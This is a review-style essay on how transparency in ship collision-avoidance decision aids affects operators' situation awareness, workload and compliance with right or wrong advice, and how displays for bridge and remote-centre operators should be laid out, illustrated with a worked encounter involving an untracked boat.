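The review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir helps to explain why the two maritime experiments differ. They searched for experiments published between 2000 and the start of 2021 that compared more and less transparent automation in safety-critical work. From 1,714 search results they kept 17, the oldest from 2014. None of the 17 took place on a ship's bridge. Nine were military, mostly with drones or ground troops, and the others covered cars, aviation, civil defence, nuclear power and robotics.

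Transparency tended to help. Nine of the experiments measured situation awareness, and each found an improvement or no effect. Only two found higher workload. The clearest pattern related to the participants' tasks.

| Participants' task | Nearest role at sea | Experiments | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to proposals | Officer with an advisory system | 6 | No change | Usually better judgement of proposals, mixed effects on speed |
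| Supervise and intervene | Operator of a ship that steers itself | 5 | Mostly lower or unchanged | Mostly better |
| Monitor only | Supervisor standing by ashore | 6 | Mixed | Hardly measured |

The evidence is weakest for supervisors who stand by until the system signals for help, the role in which an undetected boat is most worrying. Researchers rarely measured performance in the monitoring experiments because participants only had to watch.

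The participants also limit how much the results can show about ships. Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or members of the public. Only four used people with experience of the task, and in two of those four they were ordinary drivers. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Van de Merwe's own experiment, with 34 trained navigators, is better evidence about ship bridges than most of these.

The most instructive case comes from nuclear power. Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments in which licensed operators ran a simulated plant. In the first two, which dealt with automation of individual components, displays showed the automation's activity beside the component concerned, and operators also heard spoken messages. They responded faster to faults, noticed more deviations and found the work less complex.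 Their awareness improved only in the second experiment, when the messages covered why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

In the third experiment, automation carried out whole procedures across the plant, and separate displays showed what it was doing. Awareness, workload and task success did not change, but operators noticed fewer deviations and made fewer checks. The reviewers think the operators may not have been able to watch the plant and the automation at once, and that the separate displays drew their attention away. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in extending the principle from components to this kind of automation.

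A collision avoidance system that plans and makes its own turns is closer to the automation in the third experiment. If its reasoning appears on a separate screen, the officer may study the explanation of A while the echo of B crosses the radar. Van de Merwe's mock-ups avoid part of this problem by putting the track, colours and circles on the radar picture, although the tables are still beside it. In the slides, van de Merwe includes poorly integrated information and information lost in the noise among the limits of transparency.

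More detail does not always improve awareness. In one of the reviewed experiments, a robot's messages described what it had detected and which way it would turn. Adding that the purpose was to avoid a collision made no difference to participants' awareness, presumably because they could already guess the purpose.

### Why the two maritime experiments differ

Van de Merwe and colleagues found better awareness without more workload, while Madsen and colleagues found uneven gains and some passivity. Both findings can be right because the participants had different tasks. Van de Merwe's 34 navigators had to interpret what a system was doing, which the display was designed to show. Madsen's participants had to manage an encounter in a simulator, and could lose track of one part of it while reading about another.

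The two experiments may also have measured different kinds of awareness. Van de Merwe and colleagues used better level 2 awareness to mean better comprehension of the system's reasoning. An operator can fully understand why the system chose 030° and still not know about B. Endsley distinguishes awareness of the task from awareness of the AI, and an experiment that scored the two separately would show whether the layers improve one at the expense of the other.

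Movement probably matters too. Participants looking at a still picture can take their time over the codes and tables because nothing moves. In a moving encounter, the safe courses shift while the operator reads, so the explanation may be out of date by the time they finish. An operator who reads too slowly can also miss the chance to manoeuvre.

### Layers that appear when needed

Both experiments indicate that no fixed amount of information will suit every encounter. The simplest solution is to let the operator show or hide layers of the display. An officer dealing with a single crossing ship could show only the decision, then add the analysis if the turn to 060° looks larger than needed to avoid A alone.

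Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies and propose an "adaptive transparency" framework, in which the system estimates the operator's state in real time and adjusts what it explains and when. It might hide detail from an overloaded operator and restore it when traffic thins. They list brain activity among the ways to measure the operator's state, but recording it seems hard to do throughout a night watch, even if it may be practical in a laboratory.

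If an adaptive display shows or hides the green circles according to the operator's workload, it also makes a missing circle harder to interpret. The lack of a circle around B could mean that the system has not detected B or only that it has hidden the layer. The officer is most likely to be overloaded in crowded water, where small untracked boats are most common and the circles are most useful. A system could safely adapt the length of its explanations or the number of tables, but the marks that show which targets it has tracked should always stay visible.

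The operator must also be able to act on what a layer shows. As van de Merwe notes in the slides, transparency has little effect without a means of control. An officer on the bridge who sees that B has no circle can refuse the turn to 030°, but a supervisor ashore gains very little from seeing this if they can neither add B to the system's picture nor stop the turn in time.

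## Whether operators follow good advice and reject bad advice

An operator who can stop a turn must still decide when to. In the worked encounter, a good display would lead the operator to accept 060° when the system has a track for B, and to refuse 030° when it has none. Few of the experiments described so far tested whether a display helps operators make such choices. Most measured whether people understood the system, liked it or knew what was around them. Madsen and colleagues included suboptimal routes but did not report how often the students followed them.

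### Understanding, trust and compliance

Understanding means knowing what the system is doing and why. Trust is an attitude, roughly a willingness to rely on the system when something is at stake. Compliance is the behaviour of following a recommendation, whether it is right or wrong. An officer may understand why the system proposes a course of 030°, have little trust in it, and still comply because there is no time to work out anything better.

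*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence, a broader term for relying on automation in practice. The average correlation across people was quite low, so those who trusted a system more did not necessarily rely on it more. A master's thesis by Short (2026), *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, cites evidence that trust predicts dependence less well when workload is high. If this also holds at sea, trust questionnaires will predict officers' reliance on a system least well in heavy traffic.

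Trust also changes during an encounter. Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation*, showed 26 people with varied maritime experience a simulated autonomous ship avoiding a vessel approaching from starboard. Their trust grew while nothing was happening, fell sharply when the ship chose and made its manoeuvre, and then partly recovered. Very early or very late turns lowered trust. The turn to 060° could therefore lower it too, because the turn has to start at least 17 minutes before the closest approach to A and may look premature to someone who has not thought about B. However, the participants only watched, so the study does not show whether they would have intervened.

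Compliance is easier to observe than trust, but an operator who does nothing is counted as rejecting the advice of an advisory system and as accepting the decision of a system that steers by itself. The same distracted operator would therefore look sceptical in a test of the first system and trusting in a test of the second. A fair test should require operators to respond actively, whether they accept or reject what the system proposes.

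### Counting the two kinds of acceptance separately

A single compliance rate mixes good decisions with bad ones, so researchers need to measure both the share of correct proposals that operators accept and the share of wrong proposals that they reject.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a system makes 100 proposals, 90 right and 10 wrong. With a plain route display, operators accept 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. After the designer adds a persuasive explanation, operators accept 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones.

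| | Plain route | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals accepted | 72 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Wrong proposals accepted | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Total accepted | 76 | 87 |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 85 |
| Total cost, if accepting a wrong proposal costs 10 and refusing a right one costs 1 | 58 | 69 |

The explanation increases compliance and the number of correct decisions. Operators make nine fewer unnecessary refusals but two more dangerous acceptances, so the ship is less safe overall if a dangerous acceptance does more than 4.5 times as much harm as an unnecessary refusal. That ratio depends on what the operator does after refusing. Refusing the advised course of 060° and steering 070° does very little harm, while refusing it and steering 030° could be as bad as accepting wrong advice.

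Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions, separates two things that the explanation might have changed. Let H be the share of right proposals accepted and F the share of wrong proposals accepted, and let z convert a share into a position on the normal curve. Then

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias c = −½ · (z(H) + z(F))

A higher d′ means that people are better at telling right advice from wrong. A more negative c means that they are more inclined to agree with any advice. In the example, d′ fell from 1.09 to 1.03 with the explanation, while c went from −0.29 to −0.77. The explanation made operators more inclined to agree with the advice, but no better at judging whether it was right.

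A close match between an operator's compliance rate and the aid's reliability can also mislead, although some researchers treat it as good calibration. If 90 of a system's 100 proposals are right, an operator who accepts 90 at random will match its reliability but will, on average, accept nine of the ten wrong proposals. That operator will make only 82 correct decisions, compared with 90 for one who accepts every proposal.

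### Students with an imperfect aid

The longest series of nautical experiments on compliance began with *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance* (Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020), which tested an aid that recommended which way to turn. The aid based its advice only on distance from the other ship in the first experiment, and also on efficiency and the rules of the road in the second. The student participants relied on the aid heavily but not totally. They were more willing to follow advice that agreed with the rules, even when following it reduced the passing distance.

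*Effect of Procedural Elements on Trust and Compliance* (Pharmer, Wickens and colleagues, 2021) tested a version that included the rules in its calculation. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) describes that experiment in more detail, along with one from 2022, so it adds analysis but no new participants.

The 72 participants in the 2021 experiment were psychology undergraduates working online on their own computers. Each saw 40 encounters with one other ship, shown from above. After 16 seconds the aid gave its advice, and the participant had 8 seconds to pause the simulation and choose a turn of 15° or 30° to either side. They could not change speed. The advice was wrong in four of the 32 encounters that needed a turn, so the aid was 87.5% reliable. Participants knew that it made mistakes but not how many.

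For each direction, the aid added three penalties, each between 0 and 1, for a small passing distance, delay and breaking the rules. It recommended the direction with the lower total. For example, if a left turn scored 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0, and a right turn scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0, the totals would be 1.3 and 1.6, so the aid would recommend turning left even though that would break the rules.

Participants followed 82% of the correct advice to turn right but only 61% of the correct advice to turn left, a very large difference (Cohen's d = 3.27). Those who followed correct advice had an average passing distance of 61 pixels, compared with 32 for those who refused it, a large effect (partial η² = 0.40).

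Participants were much worse at spotting wrong advice. They accepted 72% of the correct turn recommendations and 68% of the wrong ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart. Each person received only four wrong recommendations, but there were 72 participants. In the 2020 work, students had accepted 85% of the wrong advice, perhaps because some of it told them to turn right, which they preferred anyway.

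Pharmer and colleagues argue that telling participants beforehand which factors the aid uses made them more willing to follow it. Compliance with turn advice rose from 66% in 2020 to 72%, and the increase came from left turns, where compliance rose from 48% to 61%. This evidence is weak because the two groups took part at different times, and the aid's calculation and the participants' scoring changed along with the instructions. Elsewhere in the paper, the earlier left-turn figure is 63%, and if that is correct, compliance with left-turn advice did not rise. In the abstract, Pharmer and colleagues credit the instructions with better performance, but in the general discussion they conclude that passing distances did not improve on those of 2020.

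It is also debatable whether reluctance to turn to port is a fault. In the simulation, the other ship did not respond to the participant's turn. At sea, the rules let each officer predict what the other will do, and a port turn may conflict with a starboard turn by the other ship. An officer who refused a proposal of 347° across A's bow would probably be right, but would appear under-reliant in this experiment.

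### A confidence figure beside the advice

If people cannot tell wrong advice from right, the system could at least show when its advice is uncertain. In *When Transparency Fails*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022) showed half of 56 psychology undergraduates the aid's confidence in each recommendation as a percentage. The task was otherwise much the same, but the aid was now wrong in 8 of the 32 encounters that needed a turn (75% reliability).

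| Measure | Without confidence | With confidence | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 74.5% | 76.2% | 0.15 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 51.3% | 60.6% | 0.29 |
| Passing distance, correct advice | 47.8 pixels | 50.0 pixels | 0.20 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The data favour no difference by about three to one for correct advice, but only by about two to one for wrong advice, so the confidence figure could still have made people accept more bad advice.

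The figure itself may have contributed to the problem. Pharmer and colleagues tied it to the difficulty of each encounter, and they defined an encounter as more difficult when the two directions differed less in passing distance.

| Encounter | Confidence shown | Advice actually correct | Compliance, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% to 80% | 100% | 81% |
| Medium | 70% to 74% | 73% | 73% |
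| Difficult | 65% to 69% | 59% | 64% |

The confidence shown varied by only 15 percentage points, while the advice ranged from always right to barely better than chance. A participant who saw 68% confidence for one recommendation and 76% for the next had little reason to treat them differently.

Pharmer and colleagues expected participants to rely on the aid more in harder encounters, but they relied on it less. This was partly because the aid gave wrong advice only in the medium and difficult encounters, and participants rejected some of it. But participants also followed correct advice less often in difficult encounters than in medium ones. The researchers suggest that participants saw the aid make mistakes on hard problems, lost trust in it, and overestimated their own ability.

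Participants passed the other ship at an average of 56 to 58 pixels when they accepted wrong advice, but at only 21 pixels when they refused it. Advice was classed as wrong based on a combined score for distance, delay and rules, so it could still produce the wider pass, but the gap is surprisingly large. This experiment therefore cannot show that rejecting the aid's mistakes made anyone safer.

### Showing the aid's reasons

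A larger study of uninhabited vehicles gave a more favourable result for transparency. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 undergraduates chose between two vehicles for each of 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per choice. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the aid gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. In the other half, it also showed the aid's calculation for each vehicle, including every factor it had counted, such as rain on the route.

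Tatasciore and colleagues report these averages for the students who saw no confidence information:

| Measure | Less transparent | More transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice refused | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The students made better use of the aid, with correct choices rising from about 82% to about 86%. They were correct 84% of the time without any aid in their practice missions, so the less transparent version seems to have saved them time without making them more accurate.

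All of the improvement came from students accepting more good advice (d = 0.70). The share of wrong advice they rejected did not change, although the more transparent display contained the evidence they needed. When the aid overlooked a factor, the symbol for that factor was missing from its graph, just as B would have no circle on a layered radar display. The students knew that the aid made mistakes and got feedback after every mission, but they still did not catch more of these omissions. This is the most worrying result in the section for an officer who relies on a missing circle to reveal an untracked boat.

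Other experiments have had mixed results. Van de Merwe and colleagues' review includes one in which transparency increased both correct acceptances and correct rejections, and a similar study that replicated this result. But Tatasciore and colleagues cite work by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) in which transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice, as in the invented example above. Short summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues (2023), in which transparency reduced errors much more in routine use (an effect size of 1.02) than when the automation failed (0.44). Transparency also increased dependence on the automation more during failures than in routine use, the opposite of what is wanted.

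A short written reason may not be enough either. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, by Patton, Wickens and Smith, reports an experiment in which an aid highlighted the ship most likely to be hostile, and half the participants also read why. People often followed the highlighting and became faster and more accurate, but the reason had little effect on any part of their performance.

People may stop looking at other information once they have a recommendation. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) reports that participants examined additional information more closely when they had no recommendation. However, that information improved their performance only when a recommendation accompanied it, so withholding the recommendation is not a simple solution. A ship's display could perhaps show the map of unsafe courses first and the proposed route a few seconds later, if the encounter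 allows the delay.

Tatasciore and colleagues also tested displaying the aid's confidence, but in simpler terms than Pharmer's percentages. About half the students saw a label of "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90% or 60%. They followed the aid more often when it was highly confident, accepting 91% of the correct advice but rejecting only 64% of the wrong advice. When it was somewhat confident, they accepted 87% of the correct advice and rejected 74% of the wrong advice. The two effects cancelled out, so these students were no more accurate overall than those without the label.

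In principle, the label should have helped. The students were right in about 83% of practice missions, so the best simple strategy was to accept advice labelled 90% and ignore advice labelled 60%. That would have made about 86% of their choices correct, compared with 83% with the less transparent display. A confidence label is more useful when low confidence means the advice is probably wrong. In a 2006 study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, McGuirl and Sarter found that confidence information did reduce the acceptance of wrong advice. Low-confidence advice in their study was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by always disagreeing with it.

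None of this would help if the system were not tracking B. A system calculates its confidence from what it has detected, so without B the encounter would look like a simple crossing with one ship, and the system would probably report high confidence in 030°. Operators would then be least likely to refuse the advice. Tatasciore and colleagues warn of this danger when automation has missed information or has no access to it.

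### Navigators with manoeuvre advice

None of the participants in the compliance experiments by Wickens, Pharmer or Tatasciore was a working navigator, and each made one simple choice at a time. The study of Wärtsilä's AIM system was much closer to real work. For *Navigators’ views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*, Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022) interviewed the 19 Swedes who used the system in a full-mission bridge simulator. Seven were final-year students, and the rest included officers, pilots and instructors. Fifteen already had a positive view of decision support, and nobody had a negative one.

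Each person completed three scenarios in good visibility and calm weather, some with AIM and some without, but never the same scenario both ways. Each scenario had three ships, and counting each ship as a separate run gives 33 runs with AIM and 30 without.

Weber and colleagues asked the navigators to write down a plan before each run. In 73% of cases, the plan largely matched AIM's main suggestion, apart from its timing. The researchers judged that the navigator probably abandoned the original plan for one of AIM's suggestions in 11 runs. They found no influence from AIM in 16 runs and unclear evidence in 2. They did not assess whether the 11 changes were improvements, so the figures show how often navigators followed AIM's advice but not whether they were right to do so.

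There were too few runs to draw statistical conclusions from the ships' tracks. Compliance is also hard to score at sea because it can be difficult to say which choice was correct, as one scenario shows. A ship with land to starboard was overtaking another, and a third was approaching head-on from 12 miles away. AIM suggested that the overtaking ship turn to port, which would keep it clear of the land. But under Rule 14, ships meeting head-on should each turn to starboard, and only one participant had considered a port turn. Most of those steering the overtaking ship seem to have relied on the oncoming ship to turn far enough to make room, which may also break the rules.

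In the interviews, navigators called AIM a "buddy", a "co-pilot" and a "thought checker". They liked it best when its advice matched their own judgement. If its advice differed early in a scenario, they criticised AIM strongly and soon disregarded it, and some called it potentially dangerous. They were more tolerant of later differences if the early advice had matched their judgement.

This is a sensible way to judge a new colleague, but it rewards the system for agreeing with the navigator instead of for being right. An officer who overlooks B and favours 030° would be very reassured by a system that also overlooks B. Aylward and colleagues' participants knew that they might trust AIM too much, and one said that an officer must not be "afraid to say that AIM is wrong". The researchers did not deliberately give them wrong advice, so nobody knows how often they would have said so.

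AIM sometimes drew a full circle as a last resort but did not label it as an emergency manoeuvre, and some participants took it for an equally valid suggestion. In this case, a one-word label would probably do more to help operators respond correctly than any explanation of the system's reasoning.

### Reports from ships in service

Thousands of hours at sea could provide better evidence than a 25-minute scenario, but companies have published little of it in usable form. The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* (September 2026) describes how the shipowner Seaspan extended Orca AI's watchkeeping system from limited trials to 100 ships. Managers used the recorded data to study manoeuvres on arrival and departure and to give captains feedback, and reportedly saw safety improve immediately. They also found that some risky patterns came from local pilots'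 decisions, and discussed the data with the pilots.

The account comes from Orca AI's chief executive and from Torsten Pedersen, who managed the rollout and now runs ship management for CMA CGM's own fleet. Pedersen knows the ships and has operated the system at scale, so the account is useful, but he chose to adopt the system and Orca AI sells it. The Maritime Executive gives no accident or near-miss figures and no comparison with ships that lacked the system.

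Even with figures, a before-and-after comparison could not show that the display on the bridge caused any improvement. The captains also received feedback, and may have steered more carefully because they knew the office was watching. Traffic, weather and crews also change from month to month. Figures can improve by chance too. If a company coaches the ten captains with the most close passes in March, some of them simply had a bad month and would improve in April without coaching.

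A company installing a system on 100 ships could run a much better test at little extra cost by choosing at random which 50 ships get the display first. The other 50 would record the same data with the screen switched off. Collisions are too rare to compare between the two groups, so the company would have to compare close passes or how early ships start to turn.

To measure compliance, the company would also need to log each proposal, whether the officer followed it, and whether it was right. The system's own records cannot establish whether a proposal was right. If the system had no track for B, a proposal to steer 030° would look sound in its log, so accepting it would look sensible and refusing it needless. Someone would have to check the raw radar and camera recordings to find the boat.

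## Fitting the displays into bridge and remote-centre work

The raw radar picture is also useful during the encounter, because it may be the only screen that shows an untracked B. Where a designer puts the system's circles, colours, routes and reasons therefore affects whether the operator notices B.

### Where to put the information

| Place | What the operator already sees there | What suits it | An untracked B |
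|---|---|---|---|
| ECDIS | Planned route, depths, AIS targets | The proposed route | Absent, unless the radar picture lies on top |
| Radar | Raw echoes, tracked targets | Target marks, unsafe courses | An echo without a circle, if B returns one |
| Camera view | The sea | Bounding boxes | A boat without a box |
| Separate screen | Nothing | Tables, longer explanations | Absent |

The route fits naturally on the ECDIS, which also shows whether 060° leads into shallow water. Marks for other ships fit better on the radar, which suits officers' habits. British and Danish accident investigators interviewed 155 ECDIS users and observed voyages on 31 ships in 2018 (MAIB, *Collaborative study on the application and usability of ECDIS published*). *ECDIS application and usability*, their report published by DMAIB, found that nearly all users treated radar plotting as their main tool for avoiding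 collisions.

Some users insisted that officers should not use AIS for this purpose. Others accepted without question the CPA that the ECDIS calculates from AIS, partly because they had forgotten where the figure came from. An officer who checked 030° in this way would find nothing wrong with it if B had no AIS.

Users who had radar, AIS and the chart on one display generally felt that it improved their situation awareness, and they did not complain that the radar overlay cluttered the chart. Some users, particularly older ones, found the screens too small, and one chief officer wanted 90% of the screen for the picture and 10% for data. These are opinions, so they don't show whether the display actually helped.

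In *Effects of coherent, integrated, and context-dependent adaptable user interfaces*, van Doorn, Horváth and Rusák (2020) tested three interfaces in a simulator with operators who manage traffic on Dutch waterways, a job related to bridge and remote-centre work. The first interface spread information over six windows in a consistent style, with vessels on one map and fixed features on another. The second combined the two maps and linked the windows, so that clicking a vessel in a list highlighted it on the map.

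| Median of 18 operators | Separate windows | Integrated |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find the vessels in an incident | 138 seconds | 57 seconds |
| Time to contact the most important parties | 485 seconds | 331 seconds |
| Workload score | 24.5 | 25.4 |

But the operators remembered less with the integrated version. When the researchers paused the simulation, fewer of them knew which vessels had an obstruction ahead. van Doorn and colleagues suggest that operators memorised information in separate windows because it took so long to find, while with the integrated version they could look again. Finding information faster is worth remembering less of it, as long as the display is complete. The experiment was small and compared many measures, so some of the differences may be due to chance, but the time savings are large enough to matter.

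Colour does not make up for poor placement. Müller-Plath and colleagues had 16 students take a simulated coaster through a Danish fjord, with the view from the bridge on a large screen and a chart on a tablet. The tablet showed ships within half a mile in bright red. When the ship was on autopilot, the students reported the number of red ships less accurately than when they steered by hand, although they recalled buildings on the shore slightly better. They had probably stopped checking the tablet.

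### How much sea the marks cover

Putting everything on the radar takes up space in the picture, and a designer can estimate how much. On a radar picture 320 mm across that shows 12 miles in every direction, each mile takes up 13 mm. A circle 5 mm wide on each of 30 targets would enclose 0.7% of the picture and leave the echo inside visible. A text label of 20 by 8 mm on each target would cover 6%, and each label would hide a patch of sea 1.5 miles long and 0.6 miles wide.

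After four minutes on the old course, A and B are 23 mm apart on this screen. A label below and to the left of A could then cover B's echo completely.

The map of unsafe courses can take up far more space. Shading the whole sector from 348° to 049° would tint 17% of the picture, including the water around B. Showing the same courses as a 5 mm band along the edge would cover 1%.

### Showing everything, adapting, or waiting for a request

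If the display always shows the same kinds of information, a missing circle always means the same thing, and the operator learns where to look. But a full display is crowded even during the hours when nobody needs it, and it takes longer to read when the operator has to use it.

In *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems*, Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues reviewed 14 empirical articles and found that researchers' emphasis had moved from high, fixed transparency to transparency that adjusts to the person and the situation. This trend reflects what researchers recommend, which is weaker evidence than a trial showing that adaptive displays work better.

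Zhang and colleagues propose the most detailed maritime version. Their framework uses CPA and TCPA, confidence in the sensors, traffic density, visibility, the quality of the communication link and signs of the operator's state, such as slow responses. An "explanation manager" then selects from an overview, the reasons, the uncertainty, the alternatives and a special explanation for an emergency takeover.

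Operators need more explanation when risk is higher but less when their workload is higher, and in heavy traffic both rise together. A designer has to decide which takes priority. One way to handle this conflict is to keep the amount of information roughly constant and change its content, for example by replacing a general status message with the one comparison that matters for the turn.

Risk is also a poor trigger for showing an explanation. Under the colour limits invented earlier, an explanation that appeared when A turned red would come about seven minutes too late for the turn to 060°. The time left to make the proposed turn would be a better trigger. Neither trigger helps if the system isn't tracking B.

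The third interface that van Doorn and colleagues tested was adaptive. It opened an extra map at the site of an incident, highlighted alternative routes and added traffic forecasts when the waterway became busy. The twelve operators with usable results answered skippers' questions about what would happen next more accurately with it than with separate windows. But they were slower to open the details of the vessels involved, and did worse on several questions asked when the simulation paused. The researchers did not report a direct statistical comparison with the integrated version, so the benefit of the adaptive features alone is uncertain.

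In confined waters, ECDIS alerts tend to become more frequent just when officers are looking outside more. DMAIB describes officers who disabled the alarms or acknowledged them without investigating. Accident investigators have found similar habits on coastal and open-sea passages, where a lone officer who is not watching the screen most needs an alarm. If an adaptive display adds panels at the busiest times, officers will probably learn to dismiss those too.

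An automatic change to the display should add or highlight one item, in a space reserved for it, and never move what the operator is reading. Air traffic control faces the same problem. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, held workshops with expert controllers to establish when automation may change over, how far ahead it should preview its actions and which explanations it should include. Their interface also shows whether the controller or the automation is handling each task, which would be useful on a ship about to turn by itself.

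Showing reasons only on request avoids unwanted changes. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested this approach in two studies with the uninhabited-vehicle task described earlier. Participants who could choose asked for the more detailed display on 41% of missions. They asked more often when a mission seemed difficult, but no more often when the stakes were higher. Having the choice did not improve their use of the advice compared with a fixed display.

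This is a problem in the worked encounter because the turn that needs checking, to 030° for one crossing ship, seems easy. An operator will probably ask why the system proposes 060° but is less likely to ask about 030°.

The rest of the display may need only modest adaptation. Hochgeschurz, Motz and colleagues (2021) asked 80 navigators what information and functions they need in port areas, in confined waters and on the open sea. A designer could offer a preset for each of these, which the officer selects. DMAIB found that complicated menus, limited knowledge of the system and company instructions discouraged officers from adjusting their ECDIS at all, so officers would probably use three good presets more than many separate settings.

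### On the bridge and ashore

An officer on own ship has usually been watching A for some time and can feel the ship move. A remote operator has only what the ship transmits, and may have been looking at another ship until the call came.

Moving the bridge equipment ashore does not solve this. *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain* (Saghafian, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2018 study in which people monitored six cargo ships with ordinary ECDIS, radar and closed-circuit television. These tools had not been adapted for use ashore, and they reduced situation awareness, slowed decisions and made people more likely to defer to the automation.

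Even adding a camera view can change an operator's decision. Zhang and colleagues describe a simulator comparison where an operator with radar plotting and a narrow camera view slowed down before turning sharply, a more cautious manoeuvre than with radar plotting alone. The operator said that a full view from the bridge would have allowed an earlier assessment. This seems to be one person's experience, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how large it is.

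The number of ships each operator supervises also matters. Under one proposal that Zhang and colleagues discuss, an operator would supervise up to six ships in quiet open water, inspecting each for about ten minutes every hour. Each ship would then go 50 minutes without attention. In the worked encounter, A closes from 12 miles to its nearest point in 42 minutes, so the whole encounter could fall between two inspections, leaving the operator entirely dependent on the system to alert them.

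In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) tested how well 32 gamers and navigators responded to critical events while supervising one or three simulated vessels. Each participant first took over after the automation had detected an event, then had to detect one without its help. They performed worse with three vessels than with one, with 20 seconds available than with 60, and without decision support. Half an hour of passive monitoring was more boring than five minutes but had only minor effects on performance. Neither gamers nor navigators did better overall, though a longer encounter with several ships might give navigators more chance to use their knowledge.

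Saghafian, Park and colleagues describe an experiment in which one operator managed two vessels. Experienced operators reported less workload but took longer to respond, apparently out of caution.

The best available figure for how long an operator needs to get their bearings comes from research on cars. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, cite research in which people needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking control of an automated vehicle. A remote operator may well need longer, because a driver can look through the windscreen.

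Two ships may also call at once. Suppose each ship calls at random once an hour and each call takes four minutes. With six ships, the other five keep the operator busy for about 20 minutes in every hour, so roughly one call in three has to wait. With three ships, about one in eight does. Calls that have to wait do so for two minutes on average. Own ship realistically has two and a half minutes for the turn to 060°, so an operator who arrives after an average wait has 30 seconds left.

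Whoever takes the call also needs to know what has already happened, such as how long A has held its course, whether B has moved and whether anyone has radioed either ship. A replay and a short list of timed events could show this. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* (Josten, 2026), a review of 51 publications, cites research linking successful information handoffs to better awareness and mission success. Josten counts a handoff as evidence of shared thinking only if the receiver uses the information, so a summary on the screen isn't enough. If there is time, the system could ask the incoming operator to mark the ships that limit the turn.

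A summary can also pass on a mistake. Josten suggests that the bridge team of the Norwegian frigate *Helge Ingstad*, which collided with a tanker in 2018, had settled on a wrong picture of the situation and then looked for information that confirmed it. If the system's summary omits B, the remote operator also starts with a wrong picture.

Officers on board may soon be in a similar position. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* reports that in June 2026 the Korean companies Avikus, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and Polaris Shipping, together with ABS, began studying a bridge that could be empty during quiet ocean passages. The test case is a 325,000-tonne ore carrier, and Polaris will consider crew response times when deciding where the bridge needs a crew. An officer who hurries up from a cabin can look out of the window but will not have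 seen the situation develop, and at night their eyes will not have adapted to the dark.

### One layout for the worked encounter

The layout below combines these choices on the same 320 mm radar picture, with A, B and 28 harmless targets. It is an untested illustration, and the reading times are guesses for a trained operator. The following elements appear at first glance.

| Element | Place | Share of radar picture | Reading time |
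|---|---|---|---|
| Thin circle on every tracked target | Radar | 0.7% | 5 seconds, to look for echoes without one |
| CPA and TCPA beside A | Radar | 0.2% | 2 seconds |
| Thick outline and label on B, because it affected the turn | Radar | 0.2% | 2 seconds |
| Route to 060° with time marks | Radar and ECDIS | 0.2% | 3 seconds |
| Ring marking 348° to 049° as unsafe | Edge of the radar picture | 1.0% | 2 seconds |
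| "030° would pass B at 0.3 miles" | Strip below the radar picture | None | 3 seconds |
| Countdown to the last moment for the turn | Same strip | None | 1 second |

Together these take about 18 seconds to read and cover 2.3% of the picture. The sentence compares 060° with the smallest turn on the planner's list that would clear A alone, because an operator who had overlooked B would probably choose that turn. A turns red only when it sets off the radar's own CPA alarm.

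Everything else waits for a request.

| Element | Place | Space | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a course the operator chooses | Strip below the radar picture | None extra | 5 seconds |
| Slider showing future positions | Radar | About 1% while in use | 15 seconds |
| Camera view of the water ahead | Camera screen | Its own screen | 10 seconds |
| Replay of the last ten minutes at 60 times normal speed | ECDIS | Covers the chart while it runs | 10 seconds |
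| Target tables and sensor status | Separate screen | One panel | 20 seconds |

An officer already on watch could skip the replay and study everything else in 68 seconds, well within the two and a half minutes. A remote operator who needed 27 seconds to get oriented and then looked at everything would have about 45 seconds left to decide. With only 30 seconds in total, there is time for only the first table.

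When a remote operator receives a call, the replay and the camera view should open automatically on screens that are otherwise free. The camera needs to sweep from the present course to about 10° beyond the proposed one. A camera with a 5° view pointed along 030° would miss B, which lies at 034.5°.

If the system has no track for B, the strip shows "000° would pass A at 0.35 miles", the ring is clear from 026° onwards, and the countdown shows plenty of time to turn to 030°. The only warning on the radar is an echo without a circle, and a small fibreglass boat may not return an echo. The operator then has to find B through the window or in the camera view. The strip should have two buttons beside it, one to stop the turn and one to add an object by hand, so that the system can recalculate and propose 060° while that course is still safe.
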